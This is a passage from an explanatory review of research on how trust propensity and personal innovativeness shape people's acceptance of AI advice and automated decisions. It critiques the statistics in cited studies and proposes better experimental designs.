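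The average was 4.85 for the blue-chip share and 3.84 for the penny stock. The experiment measured people's attitude to using AI for investment decisions, but not their trust propensity or innovativeness. Chua and colleagues conclude that a favourable attitude is enough for people to accept the AI's advice when the risk is low, but that when the risk is high, people also consider whether they trust the AI and think it accurate.

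| Path to intention | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to AI | .45 | .39 |
| Trust in AI | −.05 (not significant) | .21 |
| Perceived accuracy | −.16 (not significant) | .19 (not significant) |

The evidence for the differences between the columns is much weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a *t* value of 4.08 for the difference between .45 and .39, which would make it highly significant. But the coefficients have standard errors of .14 and .12, so the difference of .06 is only a third of its standard error. The differences for trust and accuracy aren't significant either when calculated this way. The published values are about what one gets by treating the standard errors as standard deviations and dividing them by the square root of the sample size a second time.

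Attitude also has an indirect effect, because people who like the idea of AI advice trust it more and think it more accurate. Adding up all the routes gives a different picture from the first row of the table:

> low risk: .45 + .68 × (−.05) + .66 × (−.16) = .31
>
> high risk: .39 + .75 × .21 + .73 × .19 = .69

A favourable attitude therefore seems to have mattered more when the risk was high, but the higher stakes also lowered people's baseline willingness. In the penny-stock group, a person with an average attitude scored slightly below the middle of the scale. To be as willing as the average person in the blue-chip group, she would have needed an attitude almost one standard deviation more favourable.

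This experiment is limited evidence for several reasons. People may have turned down the penny stock because they dislike penny stocks, and no group received the same advice from a human. The two groups also differed more than random assignment would normally produce. The blue-chip group was five years older on average, and 23 people in the penny-stock group had only school qualifications, compared with none in the blue-chip group. Participants rated their attitude to AI after seeing the recommendation, so the penny-stock recommendation may have lowered their ratings. Nobody invested any money, so the experiment measured intentions rather than actual investments.

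### People who don't get to choose

Ana can overrule the loan software, but the applicant it scores can't. For the applicant, "accepting" an automated decision means something like considering it fair or not contesting it. The bank has already adopted the software, so neither trait can affect whether the applicant adopts it.

Some people can avoid automated decisions more easily than others. A loan applicant who dislikes them can try another bank, and a job applicant can withdraw but gives up the chance of getting the job. Someone who claims a state benefit usually has only one agency to apply to. Innovativeness could matter when people have an alternative, for instance if it leads them to pick a bank that promises a decision within seconds. When they have no alternative, a trait can influence only how they judge the decision and whether they appeal.

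The experiments on advice and delegation can't be used to estimate how the traits affect people's reactions to automated decisions about themselves. Participants either made the decision themselves or chose to hand it over, and none was the subject of a decision about a job, a loan or a benefit. The correlation of .16 with delegating pictures may therefore not carry over to how fair a rejected applicant finds the rejection.

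A suitable test would measure applicants' propensity to trust machines some weeks before a loan decision, then randomly assign whether software or a loan officer decides and whether the loan is approved. Varying the outcome matters because people who get the loan will tend to find the procedure fair. Trusting applicants might rate the officer's decisions as fairer too, which would suggest a generally favourable outlook. To show that the trait concerns machines, it would have to affect fairness ratings more for the software's decisions than for the officer's. Detecting that interaction would require a large sample.

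When a human still signs off the decision, that person's disposition matters as well as the applicant's. If one loan officer is more inclined than another to follow the software, the same applicant may get a loan from one and not the other, however much she trusts machines. An applicant who doesn't appeal also hasn't necessarily accepted the decision. She may think it unfair but be unable to wait months for a reply.

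## Whether the traits matter less as people gain experience

People may use an AI system, such as loan software, for years, but most experiments on trust in AI measure reactions within an hour of first encountering a system. If people rely on their general tendency to trust only when they lack evidence about a system, the influence of trust propensity should shrink as they see how well the system works. Personal innovativeness should likewise be a better predictor of who tries a system than of who keeps using it.

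### Three layers of trust

In *Trust in Automation*, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies of people working with automated systems and sorted the variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is another name for trust propensity. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as whether Ana has ten minutes or a whole morning for a case. Learned trust is her evaluation of this particular software, based on what she knows about it and has seen it do.

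*More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) divides learned trust further into the trust a person has in a system just before using it and the trust that develops during use. David, who waited until his colleagues had used the software for two years, had some learned trust before he opened it. Disposition should therefore matter most for people who start using a system before anyone can tell them about it.

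### What the same evidence does to two people

A simple rule shows how a disposition could lose its influence. It treats a person's expectation as a number of imagined earlier cases and adds the real cases to them as they come in:

> belief = (imagined correct answers + observed correct answers) ÷ (all imagined and observed answers)

Suppose Ana expects the software to be right 80 per cent of the time and Ben expects 40 per cent. Each holds this expectation as firmly as if it came from seeing ten answers, so Ana starts with 8 imagined correct answers and Ben with 4. They then see the same real answers, and 70 per cent of these are correct.

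| Answers seen | Correct | Ana's belief | Ben's belief | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| 10 | 7 | 75% | 55% | 20 |
| 40 | 28 | 72% | 64% | 8 |
| 90 | 63 | 71% | 67% | 4 |

Neither of them has become a different sort of person. Their ten imagined cases simply count for less among ninety real ones.

Under the same rule, if the first answer is wrong, Ana's belief falls from 80 to 73 per cent and Ben's from 40 to 36. Ana loses about twice as much, which narrows the gap between them. If the first answer is correct, Ana gains only 2 points and Ben gains 5. A larger drop among trusting people after an error is therefore expected if the trait's effect fades with experience, and doesn't show that the error shocked them.

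Real people learn more slowly than this. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 Americans worked with a simulated AI assistant and said after every round how likely it was to be right next time. Before starting, they had also said how much one correct or one wrong answer would change their minds, and the researchers used this to work out how many imagined cases each person's starting expectation was worth. Participants' expectations then moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule prescribes. At that rate, after ten answers Ana and Ben would still be 30 points apart instead of 20.

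### Trust before and after use

The best-known test of whether the traits' influence fades with experience is *Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (Merritt and Ilgen, 2008). In the study, 255 students searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons with help from an automated aid, and answered the same six trust questions before and after working with it. The early answers could reflect only the students' dispositions, while the later ones could also reflect how the aid had performed. The two sets of answers related differently to other variables.

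Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues (2020), in *Do you still trust me?*, conclude that dispositional trust affected how trustworthy people found the aid before they used it, but not after extended use. *Trusting Robocop* gives a more cautious summary, that disposition was related to trust "particularly earlier in the interactive process". Even with experience, the students did not fully agree. Their perceptions of the aid explained 52 per cent of the variance in trust beyond what its actual characteristics explained.

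Merritt and Ilgen also found that the propensity to trust machines interacted with the characteristics of the machine, which makes a weak correlation after use harder to interpret. Suppose that propensity correlated with trust after use at .30 among students who used a good aid and at −.30 among those who used a poor one. Pooling the two groups would give a correlation near zero, and the trait would seem to have stopped mattering even though it mattered in both groups. A null result after use is evidence that the trait matters less with experience only if the result also holds separately for good and bad systems.

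Miller and colleagues measured the decline in the traits' influence over two encounters with a robot. A humanoid household robot approached each of 28 participants twice, without error, and participants rated their trust in it beforehand and after each approach.

| Correlation with trust in the robot | Before contact | After the first approach | After the second approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust automation | .42 | .40 | .20 (not significant) |
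| Negative attitude to robots | −.47 | −.58 | −.57 |

The effect in the first row appears to fade, but 28 people are too few to be sure. The fall from .42 to .20 isn't significant (*p* is about .11), and the fall from .40 to .20 is borderline. The second row doesn't fit the theory well. If evidence outweighs people's existing dispositions, their attitude to robots should also have lost influence, but it didn't. Perhaps people learn little about the things they dislike in robots from being approached twice by a well-behaved one.

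*Changes in Trust in Automation (TIA) after performing a visual search task* reports another experiment, in which people looked for targets on a screen with and without an automated system. Those with a higher propensity to trust machines trusted the system more, and this relation was about as strong after the task as before it. Overall trust fell over the session, so participants had learned something about the system, but they may not have learned enough to weaken the relation. In the worked example, ten answers remove only half of the gap, or a quarter for a person who updates at half speed.

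### When a trusting person sees an error

Some researchers expect the opposite of fading. They argue that trusting people assume machines are nearly perfect, so their trust collapses when they see an error. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* gives the example of early ChatGPT users who trusted its output at once, including references that turned out to contain errors. The collapse counts as amplification only if it is larger than ordinary updating would produce. Ana would have to lose far more than her 7 points, perhaps ending up below Ben.

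The main evidence comes from another luggage experiment, *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso, 2015), in which 225 people searched 200 X-ray images with an aid whose reliability changed. People who expected automation to be trustworthy reacted more strongly both when the aid got worse and when it got better. Ordinary updating explains only the stronger reaction to decline, because someone who already thinks well of a machine has less room to be pleasantly surprised.

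Broken expectations don't explain the second half either. Pop's thesis (2013), which used the same task with 176 people, traced the difference to what people blamed for the errors. Those with high expectations tended to blame the situation, such as a cluttered suitcase, rather than the aid. In the later paper, the difference disappeared when the researchers manipulated what people took to be the cause. People have a reason to notice when the aid works and when it doesn't if they think it fails on cluttered suitcases, but not if they think it is simply a bad machine. The trusting participants thus learned better, rather than becoming disillusioned.

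This fits the experiments by McGrath and colleagues, in which trusting people responded more strongly to how well the AI had behaved. Trust propensity gave the dermatologists no such advantage, but they saw only 24 pictures, compared with 200 here.

Gibson and colleagues found a third pattern, in which trust was harder to damage among people more inclined to trust others. In their experiment, 49 students lent money over six rounds to a partner, either a person or a small humanoid robot, who promised to return it with a share of the profits. The partner kept the promise three times, broke it twice and then kept it again. When the partner first broke the promise, average trust fell by 1.06 points, but it fell by only about half a point for students who scored one point higher on the propensity to trust people.

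That result needs replication. The analysis tested seven variables as possible influences on the drop, and only this one was significant. Seven tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 30 per cent of the time. A second scale of trust in people showed no such effect. Breaking a promise also differs from making a mistake, so a trusting student might excuse a partner who once keeps too much money but quickly give up on software that gets sums wrong.

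*Engaging with AI* (2025) offers uncertain support for amplification. In a version of its experiment that showed participants a visualization of performance, those with high initial trust tended to end lower, and those with medium trust tended to rise. But questionnaires contain random error, and when a person's first score is unusually high, error has probably raised it. Their second score will tend to be closer to the average even if their trust hasn't changed. A study can guard against this by measuring propensity separately, before anyone has rated the system.

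Averages may also hide large differences in how people respond. *Predicting Trust Dynamics With Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang) sorts people into three groups: those who update their trust roughly according to the rule above; "oscillators", whose trust swings widely; and "disbelievers", whose trust stays very low. The groups differ on seven characteristics, including high expectations of automation. Errors would seem to have dramatic effects in a sample with many oscillators, while a sample of steady updaters would show gradual fading.

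The evidence somewhat favors fading over amplification, though the studies are small and one found neither. There is little sign that trusting people are especially prone to disillusionment. The luggage experiments suggest that they respond more than others to how reliable a system is, which can happen even as their initially higher trust fades. After a hundred cases, Ana's disposition may have very little effect on her opinion of the software, while the software's reliability may affect her opinion a great deal, and more than it affects Ben's.

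### Years of use with little evidence

The traits matter less over time only if users get evidence about how well the system works, and long use doesn't always provide much. When the loan software recommends declining an applicant and Ana declines, she never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Ben, who overrules the software and approves the loan, does find out. So Ana, the more trusting officer, learns less about the software's mistaken recommendations to decline, and her trust could last for years because nothing tests it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes research by Lu and Yin in which people with limited feedback fell back on rules of thumb and relied on the AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

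With general-purpose AI, people may also learn little from one task about how well the system will do the next. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the same assistant checked grammar, planned a day trip and answered questions about pictures. It was right 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the time respectively, and participants did ten rounds of each task in random order. People who rated the assistant 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it only 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

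Two people who finished a task 50 points apart would thus begin the next one 15 to 20 points apart, other things being equal. This is more than a rational user would carry over if the tasks were unrelated. Still, most of what people learn doesn't carry over to a new task, so disposition could matter again. Each additional point of trust propensity was associated with an initial belief about 8 points higher. That figure is an average across the start of all three tasks, and before two of them, participants had already watched the assistant work on something else.

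An officer who has used a chatbot for letters every day may still rely on her disposition when she first asks it to check a contract. Surveys often measure "experience with AI" with a single question about frequency of use, which is too coarse to show this.

A growing body of research examines trust over longer periods. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes studies of repeated legal decisions, in which trust depended on the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and when the errors occurred. Under the updating rule, the timing of errors shouldn't matter, because the final belief is the same whatever the order of the answers. The overview also describes experts who came to trust an AI over time despite knowing its faults. Their long-term trust depended partly on their own interpersonal values, so some differences between people seem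 to outlast the first encounter. To find out whether trust propensity is one of them, researchers would have to measure it before first use and follow the same people for months.

### Trying a tool and keeping it

The effect of personal innovativeness fades with experience if the trait predicts whether people first try a system better than it predicts whether they keep using it. Whether a study finds this depends on who its participants are. For example, a bank might have 100 innovative and 100 cautious officers, all free to use the loan software.

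| | Innovative officers | Cautious officers |
|---|---|---|
| Try the software | 80 | 40 |
| Still use it after a year | 40 | 20 |
| Share of triers who still use it | 50% | 50% |

A survey of all 200 officers would correctly find that innovativeness predicts who uses the software after a year. A survey of only the 120 who tried it would also be correct in finding no relation, because innovativeness affected only whether officers tried the software.

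The second survey could even show a negative relation between innovativeness and continued use. Cautious officers may try the software only if they badly need it, and people who need a tool tend to keep using it. If 30 of the 40 cautious officers who tried it kept using it, the innovative officers who tried it would be more likely to stop, though not because of their innovativeness.

Yu and colleagues surveyed 443 people who had already used an AI painting tool. Innovativeness correlated .43 with the intention to continue using it, or about .50 after correcting for the reliability of the two scales. The corrected figure is higher than the .35 that Blut and colleagues found for intentions to use technology in general, and close to the .54 for clinical AI. So innovativeness still seems to be related to intention after people have started using a tool.

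Innovative users differed mainly in being more likely to think that the tool had met or exceeded their expectations. The path coefficient from innovativeness to this judgement was .61, and the judgement predicted satisfaction, usefulness, enjoyment and the sense that other people approved. Multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding the products gives about .39, nearly the whole correlation. Yu and colleagues also report that innovativeness had no effect on satisfaction (−.01), but this result is not very informative because met expectations predicted satisfaction at .97, which left almost nothing for any other variable to explain.

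This is only one survey, and its innovativeness questions were about painting techniques. People who love trying new techniques may keep using a painting tool for reasons that don't apply to loan software. The survey also didn't check whether participants actually continued. Naji and colleagues found a coefficient of .14 among people who had never used AI at work, but their equation contained nine other predictors, so the two figures can't be compared as "before" and "after". The prediction that innovativeness matters more when people first try a tool is still plausible, and the AI surveys neither support nor refute it. A direct test would record who opens a new tool in its first month and which of those people still use it a year later.

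### When everyone has a chatbot

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. In many workplaces, having tried a chatbot no longer distinguishes innovative people from their colleagues.

Once most people have tried a technology, innovativeness will look like a weaker predictor of who has tried it, even if its link with readiness to try it hasn't changed. Suppose innovativeness correlates at .36 with an underlying readiness to try chatbots, and everyone whose readiness passes some threshold tries one. If both are normally distributed, innovativeness correlates at .29 with having tried a chatbot when half the population has done so, but at only .17 when 95 per cent have, because few people are left who haven't. Blut and colleagues found no significant weakening of the trait's effect over the years, but they compared many technologies,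 whereas this apparent weakening occurs as a single technology spreads.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing an outcome on which people still differ. Letting an AI agent carry out a multi-step task by itself may now be a better sign of innovativeness than asking a chatbot a question. It also involves giving up more control. An officer who lets an agent answer her customers is trying something new and relying on it, so innovativeness and trust propensity could both play a part.

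Carla, who tries every program but checks its work, might set up an agent on the day of its release and approve each of its emails by hand. David, who waits for others to try a program first and then follows its every recommendation, might start a year later and let the agent send emails unread. A survey that asked only whether people "use agents" would not distinguish them, and researchers who measured only innovativeness might attribute to it an effect of trust propensity. They could avoid both mistakes by asking separately when people started using agents and how much they hand over to them.

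### Does use change the traits?

Using AI systems could also change the traits that lead people to use them. Miller and colleagues describe the propensity to trust automation as the sum of a person's learning experiences with automated technology. *Remotely seeing is believing* likewise treats dispositions as persistent but open to change through long experience. If so, ten years of reliable spam filters and route planners could be part of why Ana trusts machines.

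Short experiments show how such a change might begin. The carry-over between tasks in the study by Biswas and colleagues is a small generalization from one experience to another. Biswas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated algorithms. That reluctance would amount to a lower trust propensity if it lasted for months and extended to machines of all kinds, but it would only be a passing mood if it was gone by the next day.

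The one-year stability of the PTT-A scale doesn't settle the question, because it concerns only people's rank order. Comparing average scores from before and after the spread of chatbots would be more informative, if the questions were about machines in general. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) used a scale that they describe as measuring the propensity to trust technology, but participants filled it in after watching a short video about one system, for either facial recognition by the police or biometric payments. Beltrão and colleagues stress that scores depend on the context. A higher score on such a scale after a year of use would probably reflect learned trust.

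Innovativeness scores can also rise without a change in the trait, for example when the bank adopts AI before other workplaces do. To test whether the traits themselves change or only the answers, the bank could give a randomly chosen half of its officers an AI assistant for six months, measure both traits before and after, and then offer all the officers an unrelated new program. If those who had used the assistant tried the new program sooner than the others, or needed less evidence before relying on it, using the assistant would have changed more than their opinion of that one product.
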